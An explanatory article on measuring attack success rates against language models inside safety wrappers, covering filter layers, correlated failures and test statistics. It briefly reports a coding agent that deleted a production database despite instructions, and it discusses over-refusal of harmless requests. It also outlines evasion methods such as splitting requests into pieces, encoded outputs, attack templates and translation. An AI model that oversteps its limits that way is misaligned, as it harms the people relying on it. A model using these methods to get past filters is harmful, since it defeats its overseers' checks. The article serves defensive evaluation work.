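# Measuring how language models behave under attack inside safety wrappers

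## What a safety wrapper is and why it must be tested with the model inside

A safety wrapper is the set of rules, filters and checks that a developer puts around a large language model to stop harmful answers or actions. (A large language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue text, so it can answer questions, write code or operate other software.) The wrapper is separate from the model. For example, one model from the AI company Anthropic (2026) comes in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those additions. Anyone who attacks Fable 5 is attacking the model and its safeguards together. Measuring a wrapped model under attack means finding out how often attackers get harmful help from that combination, and how many harmless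 requests the wrapper blocks.

### The path of one request

Suppose a company provides an assistant for its staff. An employee uploads a supplier's contract and asks the assistant to summarize it and email the summary to a colleague.

The input filter runs first. It receives the request, along with the contract if the developer has set it up that way, and can reject the request before the model runs. Because there is no answer to check yet, the filter may miss a harmless-looking request that would lead to a harmful answer.

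The request then joins the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model: summarise documents, give no legal advice, and never send contracts outside the company. These instructions block nothing by themselves. The model receives them in the same stream of text as the employee's request and the supplier's contract, and usually follows them. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. She gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing.

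The next layer is the model's own refusal, since developers train models to decline certain requests. In deciding whether to refuse, the model can use the whole conversation and anything it can infer from it, which is more than most outside filters have. But refusal is a learned behavior, and it can fail when the wording is unfamiliar. Baracaldo counts a model as a single layer of protection, however much safety training it has had and whatever its prompt contains.

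If the model answers, an output filter checks the text before the employee gets it. This filter works on what the model wrote, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. But it can miss answers that are harmful only when read next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past both filters in an earlier Anthropic system that checked inputs and outputs separately. They got requests past the input filter by scattering them in pieces, and they got answers past the output filter that made no sense without the input. The paper's remedy is an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model produces it, together with the conversation that led to it.

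Some wrappers also have a layer that reads the model's activations, its internal numerical state, during generation. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to two of its GPT-5.6 models for sensitive domains, alongside real-time blocking of unsafe outputs and automated searches for unsafe patterns across conversations. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also lists detection that runs outside the live exchange.

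A language model cannot send the email itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, and a rule can check the call before the software runs it. The rule receives the name of the tool and its arguments, such as the recipient's address, and can block the call regardless of what led the model to make it. In the design that *NOMOS* (2026) describes, the check relies only on facts from real tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims. However, a rule on recipients does not check whether the attached summary is accurate, defamatory or dangerous.

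### Rules, guard models and prompts

The position of a layer matters less for testing than how it makes decisions. *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), classifies them by whether they act before, during or after the model runs, and by whether they use fixed rules, statistical classifiers or another language model.

A hard-coded rule is a check in ordinary program code that gives the same result for the same text every time. A guard model is a language model trained to classify a request or a response as safe or unsafe. It can recognise paraphrases that a word list would miss, but its classification is a learned guess that can change when the wording does. An instruction in the prompt is not a check, because nothing prevents the model from violating it.

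Baracaldo sorts policies by how strictly one can define them and mechanisms by how firmly they enforce policies. A list of forbidden words is a strict policy that code can enforce firmly. "Prevent hateful speech" is a fuzzy policy, and a trained classifier is a reasonable way to pursue it, though it isn't guaranteed to work. She objects to the mismatch in the database case, where the policy was strict and firm enforcement was available, but the agent had only a prompt.

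The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the same distinction. The program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt or a project file influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

### Attacks, and the two errors of a filter

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants hostile instructions that divert the model from its task, often in material the model reads on somebody else's behalf. The supplier in the example could put a sentence addressed to the assistant into the contract, and the employee who uploads the file would be the victim. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why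 this is hard to fix. Databases once had a similar weakness, where text a visitor typed into a form could run as a command, and engineers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

Red teaming is deliberately attacking a system, by hand or with a program, to find its failures before someone else does. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red teaming against their filters.

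A filter can let an attack through (a miss) or block a harmless request (a false positive). The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. A filter can avoid every miss by blocking everything, or every false positive by blocking nothing, so a figure for one error means little without the other. Developers sometimes accept more of one error to get less of the other. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, knowing that they would block some benign and borderline uses. Anthropic also acknowledged that a new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

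### Why the parts do not predict the whole

A hard-coded rule's specification shows exactly which texts the rule blocks, but not what the model will produce in forms the rule does not recognise, because that depends on the model. Attackers also choose their inputs, so a gap that ordinary users would hit once in a million requests still matters if an attacker can find it and send every request through it. Lists of known bad phrases have this problem, and David C warns against them because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

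Testing the filter alone can also make a system look worse than it is, because the model may refuse harmful requests that the filter misses. The filter adds no protection when it catches a request the model would have refused anyway. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter lets the exchange pass *and* the model produces harmful content, so they report the share of attacks that pass the filter separately from the share that succeed.

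Suppose a tester has 10,000 attack requests and tests each layer alone. The input filter misses 10% of them, or 1,000. The model without any filter complies with 5%, or 500. To test the output filter on all 10,000 requests, the tester uses a model with no safety training to produce a harmful answer to each one. The filter misses 10% of those answers, or 1,000. How many attacks get through all three layers?

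If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure on a request makes the next layer's failure neither more nor less likely, the rates multiply: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005. That is 0.05%, or five requests. But perhaps the same inputs defeat every layer. Then the 500 requests with which the model complies all lie among the 1,000 that each filter misses, and all 500 get through, which is 5%. The two answers differ by a factor of a hundred, and the three separate tests are equally compatible with both. (They are compatible with zero as well, if the layers happen to cover each other's gaps perfectly. It would be unwise to plan on that.)

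For two layers that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If one layer fails at rate $a$ and the other at rate $b$, both fail together at the rate

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Independence is the special case $\rho = 0$. Put in the input filter's 10% and the model's 5%, and the independent case gives 0.5%. A correlation of only 0.2 raises that to 1.8%, more than three times as much. At about 0.69, the highest value these two rates permit, the result is the full 5%: the filter catches nothing that the model would have answered.

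The layers are likely to miss some of the same attacks. An attacker looking for a way through will settle on inputs that defeat several layers at once. Layers can also share a weakness even when no attacker is searching for one. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that both the model and the filters treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same softly worded requests.

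Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that measuring the correlation is no substitute for testing the assembled system. Their formula holds for two layers that judge the same input side by side. A deployed wrapper runs its layers in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds instructions changes what the next one receives. Attackers also adapt to the assembled system, and another layer may catch an input that defeats one layer in isolation. In principle, an estimate based on separate tests could therefore be too high or too low. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, wherever the comparison was precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through the assembled system than the separate results implied.

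Testing the wrapper and model together can still show which part, if any, stopped each request. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a 2026 study of one such filter, sorted every request by outcome: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered.

### Where a strict rule is enough

Some engineers would object that this applies only to soft layers, and that a strict enough rule needs no knowledge of the model. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) argues that if the policy sits outside the model's text and ordinary code enforces it, an attacker has nothing to "convince". It adds that the policy engine blocks the action by default if it hits an error.

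This is right for some properties. Code can check for an exact string or a forbidden tool call, and the result does not depend on which model wrote the output. When a user of Anthropic's Claude Code denies a whole tool, the program removes it, so even a model that an attacker has thoroughly misled cannot call it. In the contract example, a rule that permits email only to company addresses stops the supplier's trick even if nobody recognises it. David C therefore recommends such safeguards, which allow for a model that will sometimes be confused and limit what it can do.

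However, the guarantee covers only what the rule literally checks. *ToolGuardian* (2026), another system of rules for tool calls, cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and calls for tests of how much the rules cover. *NOMOS* points out that if a written policy has a defect, a layer with no judgment of its own will faithfully carry it out. It is also easy to overstate what a rule does. A Claude Code rule can block commands that match a text pattern, but a differently written command can start the same program. Anthropic therefore tells users that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and points them to sandboxing, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is written. Rules that are too strict also get in the agent's way, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* warns that developers then switch the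 protection off.

The objection fails for harmful meaning. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic limits, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic ones, such as a ban on instructions for crime. Code can check syntactic limits, but the paper gives two arguments that it cannot reliably check semantic ones. The first uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No filter can therefore reliably tell every harmful program from every harmless one, though strictly this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The second argument holds for texts of limited length. It relies on reversible transformations, which change a text's characters but preserve its meaning for anyone who can reverse them. If the model can apply any transformation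 the user specifies, any permitted output might be an encoded version of a forbidden one, and a filter that has only the output cannot rule this out. Limiting the model to pre-approved outputs would stop unexpected text but remove most of what makes the model useful.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for input filters. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, can't be solved without a set amount of computing time. A model that runs long enough to solve such a puzzle can read a harmful instruction hidden inside it, but any filter that runs much faster than the model will miss the instruction. The assumption about speed is realistic because developers want filters that need less computation than the model. The model in the proof is less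 realistic, and the paper concedes that its behaviour is contrived.

These two results rule out a general guarantee from the specification alone. They don't show that any particular filter in use today will fail, or how much an attacker can get from a real model by such means. How much an attacker can get depends heavily on the model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises of this general kind on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Anything that passed the filters in those forms came from a much less capable assistant, and nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from the filters' rules.

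## Defining and estimating the attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve, as scored by a judge, within a stated number of attempts. It usually counts goals rather than individual attacks. Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, and 30 of the requests get a harmful answer at least once. The rate is 30%, even if only 45 of the 2,000 attacks worked. A tester could also correctly report 2.25% (45 in 2,000), which is the average success rate for a single attempt. Either number is hard to interpret unless the paper states which rate it reports.

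Researchers routinely compare attack success rates to rank models or to show that a new attack beats an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often can't support these conclusions. They propose treating a reported rate as an estimate and stating exactly what quantity it estimates.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial, but "the new drug is better" is a claim about other patients. It requires evidence that the result applies to them, and agreement that three-year survival is a sensible way to compare treatments. No reasonable trial would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year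 survival on the other, but the researchers found comparisons much like this in well-cited jailbreak papers.

In place of the patient population they put a threat model with three parts, written $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$:

- The success criterion $s$ takes the original request $P$ and the system's response. It returns 1 if the response is one the system should not have given, and 0 otherwise.
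- The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ fixes which harmful requests are of interest and how often each kind comes up.
- The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows, what resources they have, and whether they develop the attack on the target itself or on some other model.

Once these are fixed, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is a definite number:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(L(\tau(P)); P) = 1 \,\right]$$

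$L$ is the system under test, and $\tau(P)$ is the request after the attacker has altered it. The probability is taken over both the choice of request and any randomness in the answer. For a wrapped model, $L$ must include both the model and its filters. Changing a filter's threshold therefore creates a new $L$, and a rate measured before the change applies to the old system.

A tester uses a judge in place of $s$ and a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$, because neither is ever directly available. The tester runs the attack on every request in the list and averages the judge's verdicts. This average is the attack success rate, which is an estimate of $\alpha$.

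Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Validity fails if the list contains requests that aren't harmful, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's. Later sections discuss both problems. Coherence can fail even with a perfect list and a perfect judge, and a larger sample doesn't help.

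A precise measurement must still meet both conditions. A tester could define a harmful answer as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such answers without error, but that rate would not measure harm.

These concerns apply when evaluators count jailbreaks and compare the counts. Red teaming that only looks for examples avoids them, because one working jailbreak proves that a system can fail, whatever distribution the request came from.

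### One try and many tries

Suppose a given request has probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer each time an attacker tries it, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, ten tries succeed 9.6% of the time and a hundred tries 63%. By 392 tries it is 98%.

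The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine. Huang and colleagues tested an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They took 8 answers from each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge ruled on that one. On Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, the attack's success rate was 0.89. The rival method, an automated search that altered each request over 500 steps and then took a single answer, had a success rate of 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

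The difference between 0.89 and 0.31 is much too large to be sampling error, which even with only 100 requests would be about 6 points either way on the higher rate and 9 on the lower. But the two rates measure different things. The higher is the chance that at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the lower is the chance that one particular answer is. A request with a 1% chance per try counts almost surely as a success under the first definition and almost surely as a failure under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the other attack is also scored on its best of 392 answers, taken from the 500 steps of its search.

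They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 answers per request under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the answers more varied. More varied answers changed the spread of success rates between requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others rose from practically zero to slightly above it, which is enough when the attacker has 49 tries.

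Their last example compares jailbreaks with simply repeating the request. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues and gave each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a setting that makes answers very varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original study, which also counted the best of about 50 tries, the strongest of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Repeating the request did about as well as the best attack, so any attack measured by a best-of-$K$ rate ought to beat plain repetition at the same $K$.

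(This is an old model, and the result doesn't carry over to current ones. The arithmetic does.)

The success rate against a safety wrapper also depends on what counts as a try. If a hard-coded rule blocks a request once, it will block every exact repetition, so $p$ is zero and $K$ is irrelevant. Repetition helps only where there is randomness, usually in the model's answer and the output filter's decision about it. Rewording the request gives the attacker a new chance at every layer, including the input filter. Best-of-100 rates for repetitions and rewordings therefore estimate different quantities, and a wrapper could do very well on one and badly on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a random alteration on each try as the tougher baseline.

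One review found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its computation out of their published code. Nobody can fix this later unless the testers recorded the verdict on every attempt. Any of these rates can be computed from those verdicts, but not from a final percentage alone.

### Ten different attacks on the same requests

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured how attack success grows with the number of attempts on four small open models. They took 200 harmful requests in dozens of languages, adapted to local circumstances, and put each one into ten attack templates, which are ready-made texts with a slot for the request. They fixed the order of the templates in advance so that no result could influence it. They switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so repeating the same prompt should have helped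 the attacker very little.

The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer. We calculated the last column ourselves by applying $1-(1-p)^{10}$ to each model's average rate for one template, as if every request were equally vulnerable.

| Model | No template, one try | One template, average of ten | Any of the first 2 | Any of the first 5 | Any of the 10 | Formula for 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
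| Apertus-8B | 8.0% | 26.1% | 43.2% | 59.3% | 64.8% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 19.2% | 32.0% | 48.5% | 60.0% | 88.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 19.6% | 17.0% | 24.6% | 39.2% | 51.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 0.45% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

For Olmo, about 20% of the requests succeeded without a template, and 52% succeeded with at least one of ten templates. The extra successes came from making ten varied attempts instead of one. A single template did no better on average than the bare request (17.0% against 19.6%, a difference well within sampling error). Neuwinger and colleagues make this point themselves and warn that the cumulative rate doesn't measure the quality of the templates. For Apertus and Llama, however, the templates did raise the success rate per attempt, by 18 and 11 points.

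For the three weaker models, the formula also gives a figure far above the observed one. The formula is correct for any one request, and the error comes from applying it to an average over requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the average success rate is 20%, and the share of requests broken stays at 20% however many attempts are made. If all 100 requests succeed 20% of the time, the average is again 20%, but ten attempts break 89% of them. Real systems lie somewhere in between. For independent repetitions, the formula applied to the average gives the highest possible best-of-$K$ rate, and the one-attempt rate gives the lowest.

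The AI security company Gray Swan states the attempt count in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, the figure for chemical misuse was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures allow a wide range of success rates over ten independent repetitions, from 5.7% to 44% for Neon and from 1.4% to 13% for Astra. Astra is stronger against a single attempt and probably against ten, but because the ranges overlap, the one-attempt figures alone can't establish that it is stronger against ten.

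### The same requests with and without attack

A rate under attack doesn't show how much the attack contributed, since some requests get harmful answers without any attack at all. The obvious remedy is to run the same requests both ways. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, has built a measure on this. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as

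$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

where the safe rate is the share of answers that the judge finds harmless. Their version 0.5, from October 2025, sends 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories to each system and has a language model judge the answers. A program then turns every request into a set of attacks, one for each tactic on a fixed list. The system answers those too, and the same judge rules on them, with the original request at hand. Across 39 open text models, the average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 points. No model did better under attack than without it.

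Pairing makes the estimate more precise, because both halves contain the same easy and hard requests. Let $b$ be the number of requests that go from safe to unsafe under attack, $c$ the number that go the other way, and $n$ the total. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

If one attack on each of 1,200 requests lowers the share of safe outcomes from 80% to 60%, and every change is from safe to unsafe ($b = 240$, $c = 0$), the 95% margin of error on the difference is ±2.3 percentage points. Two separate samples of 1,200 would give a margin of ±3.6 points. Much of this advantage disappears if many requests change in each direction. This can happen because an attack may garble a request so badly that the model gives a harmless answer instead of a harmful one. Goel and colleagues therefore propose reporting the changes in each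 direction as well as the difference.

The gap is still easy to misinterpret. Sexual content had by far the smallest gap, at 6.4 points, but it was also the least safe category both without attack (59.3% safe) and with it (52.9%). Its safety rate started low, so it had less room to drop. Ranking systems by gap alone would therefore favor those that were already unsafe without attack.

The gap also depends on the list of tactics. Every tactic has equal weight, although two had a large effect on the average score and one had almost none. Adding a few more weak tactics would shrink every system's gap without making any system safer. It would also change what Chouldechova and colleagues call the conditions $\mathcal{C}$, so the old and new gaps would no longer estimate the same thing. A real attacker has no reason to spread their effort evenly over strong and weak tactics. Goel and colleagues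 say that the score is not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs only one success.

Using the same judge with and without attack makes the comparison fair only if the judge errs equally often in both conditions, and here it evidently didn't. In a check on attacked requests, the judge wrongly marked 29.7% of harmless answers as harmful. At that rate, even a perfectly safe system would score 29.7% unsafe, but the average without attack was only 20.1%. The judge must have made fewer such errors on ordinary answers, so some unknown part of the gap comes from the difference in its error rates.

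MLCommons seems to have reached a similar view. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, it planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but that February it published version 0.7, a methodology without scores. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) keep the paired design but withhold the results, on the grounds that nobody had yet checked the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack. They argue that an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge is a little unreliable everywhere or fails to recognize a particular kind of attack.

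Version 0.7 also defines its threat model much more explicitly. The attacker is an ordinary outside user who sends one message and sees nothing of the system's internals. Prompt injection through documents or tools is out of scope. Long conversations are too, so version 0.7 doesn't test for weaknesses that appear only after the first message. Each attack goes into exactly one category according to how it works on the model, and scores are to be reported by category, so good results in some categories could not hide a weakness in another.

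### Sampling error

Suppose that 5 of 100 test requests succeed, and that the requests really are an independent sample from the distribution of interest. The textbook 95% interval for an observed proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ trials is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which here gives 0.7% to 9.3%. The formula works poorly for small proportions, and small proportions are what a good wrapper produces. Wilson's interval is a better choice. With $z = 1.96$, it is

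$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 5 successes in 100 attempts, this interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The upper end, the one that matters for safety, is about two percentage points higher than before.

When a test records no successes, the textbook formula fails because it gives a margin of error of zero. The bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the observed data and measures how much the result varies, fails in the same way, because samples drawn from data with no successes can't contain any either. Neuwinger and colleagues used a bootstrap, and for one model, Olmo-3.1-32B, their table gives a success rate of 0.0% on the original English requests, with an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. That test had 200 requests, too few to rule out a true rate of, say, half a percent.

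The right bound takes one line to derive. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. Find the $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When n independent tries produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is approximately 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 1.5% for Olmo's 200 requests and 0.3% for 1,000 independent tries without a success.

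A bound of 0.3% applies to a single try. If each try has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes another 1,000 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This follows from how the bound was derived. A run of 1,000 tries with no successes is therefore very weak evidence that the system would withstand 1,000 more.

### When tries are not independent

The rule of three also depends on the word "independent", and attempts to break a wrapper seldom are. Suppose the 1,000 failed tries were really 10 campaigns of 100, each by one red-teamer who spent a day working on one idea. If the idea is hopeless, all 100 tries fail together. If it is good, the red-teamer gets in and can probably do so again at will. The tester then has 10 independent observations. Putting $n = 10$ into the exact formula gives

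$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

so the most the tester can say, at 95% confidence, is that a campaign succeeds less than about 26% of the time. (The shortcut $3/n$ gives 30%, since it is only accurate for larger $n$.)

The 0.3% figure can be badly wrong. Suppose one red-teamer in five finds a method that works on every try from the start, so the true success rate per try is 20%. The chance that ten red-teamers in a row all miss it is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. The tester would then see 1,000 failures and report a rate below 0.3%. To push the upper bound on the success rate per campaign below 1%, the tester would need 299 campaigns without a success. Few testers can afford that many campaigns with human attackers, so a report of a small human red-teaming exercise should give the number of campaigns and the resulting bound.

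Most cases fall between full independence and complete dependence. Survey statisticians handle them with the design effect. If the tries come in clusters of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between two tries in the same cluster, then $n$ tries carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. For 10 campaigns of 100 tries, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces 1,000 tries to the equivalent of 92.

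A cluster can be a red-teamer, an attack method, or a single request tried many times. In an extreme case of the last kind, Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 harmful requests into up to 15 versions in each of 60 languages, for a total of up to 180,000. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the translated versions. If all 180,000 had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.1 percentage points either way. But all versions of a request share its subject, so a model that refuses one tends to refuse the rest. The researchers therefore resampled the 200 original requests in their bootstrap, keeping all versions of each request together. This gave an interval of 4.5% to 6.1%, eight times as wide. The 180,000 versions gave about as much precision as 3,000 independent ones.

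More versions of the same request therefore do little for the precision of the average, but they help show which requests can be broken at all. Neuwinger and colleagues kept the sentence around a request fixed and varied the harmful terms in it. They found that a tester who tried only one set of terms would have missed roughly half of the sentences that some other set could break. A tester with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on new requests, to estimate the average rate more precisely, or on more versions of the old ones, to find more of the requests that can be broken.

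### Failures too rare to observe

By the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million tries takes about three million tries without a failure. Few testers can run that many, but a popular service may well get that many requests in a day. Testers are therefore tempted to test on a small scale and extrapolate.

One way is to measure the success rate for a few tries and extend the curve to many. Putting the average into $1-(1-p)^K$ is the crudest version, and the table of attack templates shows how far off it can be. A better version lets the probability differ between requests. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$ (unrelated to the $b$ in the Resilience Gap). The share of requests still unbroken after $K$ tries is then

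$$\prod_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

Two observations are enough to fix $a$ and $b$, so the data from Neuwinger and colleagues allow a small test. For Llama-3.1-8B, 20.0% of requests succeeded on the first template and 32.0% within two. A beta distribution fitted to those two figures predicts 64% within ten, which is much closer to the observed 60% than the crude formula's 88%. The same procedure is less accurate for Apertus (81% predicted, 65% observed) and Olmo (43% predicted, 52% observed).

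Some of the error is noise, since with 200 requests the two-template figure has a margin of 6 or 7 percentage points, and the fit is sensitive to that figure. Some comes from treating the ten templates as interchangeable, when a strong template early in the order will steepen the start of the curve. The method should do better with more data and identical tries. But this extrapolation only went from two tries to ten, a factor of 5, while going from a thousand tries to a million is a factor of 1,000.

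The result for very many tries depends on requests whose success probability is close to zero. A small test can't distinguish those from requests that can never succeed, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per try has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, but a 99% chance in 50,000. Two systems could therefore have identical results over 50 tries and completely different ones over 50,000, and the extrapolated figure for both would come from the shape of the curve the tester chose.

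Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to study record floods, offers a more principled approach. The tester estimates a success probability for each request, measures how the largest of these grows with sample size, and projects that growth to a much bigger sample. This method concentrates on the worst cases, which are where rare failures come from. However, it needs the upper end of the distribution to be smooth, so that the worst request in a thousand gives some indication of the worst in a million. A model's own refusals might behave like that, but a wrapper with hard-coded rules may well not, because a rule that blocks every request in one form can have no effect on the same request in another. The success probability then jumps from zero to something large between one request and the next, and the blocked requests give no indication of the jump.

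Both methods also assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. This is a fair assumption for failures that ordinary users trigger by accident, as long as the tester has a good sample of what they ask. It is a poor assumption for attackers, because they search for inputs that work.

Even without a search, a modest change in the requests can invalidate an extrapolation. Olmo-3.1-32B, the model with no successes in 200 English requests, gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated versions, nine times the upper bound from the English test. The bound was valid only for English requests like those 200.

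## Choosing harmful and harmless test requests

A test of a wrapped model needs harmful requests, to measure how much gets through, and harmless ones, to measure how much the wrapper blocks by mistake. Both rates hold only for requests like the ones in the test. Testers also need a written policy to settle which requests are harmful.

### The parts of a request set

The policy should be specific enough that two careful readers would sort nearly every request the same way. "No help with cybercrime" is too vague. A better version might forbid working code for breaking into other people's computers, but allow explanations of how such attacks work and how to stop them. The tester then divides the policy into categories of harm, so that a good average can't hide one bad area, and collects three kinds of request:

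- Clear violations are requests that the policy plainly forbids answering. A harmful answer to one of these is a miss, and the attack success rate counts such misses.
- Near-line requests are harmless but share the topic and vocabulary of the violations. Ideally each has a harmful twin. A refusal here is a false positive, and many of them suggest that the wrapper reacts to alarming words.
- Ordinary traffic is a random sample of what users really send. Refusals here are mostly false positives too, and their rate shows how often the wrapper gets in the way of normal use.

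A good result on ordinary traffic is weak evidence about near-line requests. If one message in a thousand is about toxicology, a filter that blocks all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the refusal rate, though toxicologists will find the product useless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has an example of the two measures coming apart. Beam, a model with downloadable weights, was relatively reluctant to answer harmless requests on sensitive topics. But on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it refused only 2.3%, against 2.7% and 4.3% for two comparable models. (Zero isn't the target here, since some WildChat prompts may break one policy or another.)

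A tester also cannot infer one error rate from the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open models, mostly small and old ones, and found a correlation of −0.03 between wrongful refusal and harmful compliance. With so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, but individual cases illustrate the point. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both errors.

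Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test designers rarely match the difficulty of requests across categories, so a system may face easy requests about adult content and hard ones about hate speech. A higher failure rate in one category then reveals little about the system. Comparing categories does make sense if the harmful requests in each are a sample of those that users really send, because the failure rates then describe what happens in use.

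### Ten requests about political activities

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether supposedly harmful requests were actually harmful. Measurement theorists call this content validity, meaning that the items in a test must belong to what the test is meant to measure. They examined the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, which Llama 2 had mostly answered when Chouldechova's team simply repeated them. The set has ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of five large companies.

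The success rates were suspiciously high even without an attack. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded on the first plain try, and in some categories, including adult content, 80% to 94% did. This means that either the models were very bad at refusing harmful requests or the requests were harmless. For example, one of the adult content requests asked for tips on using dating apps.

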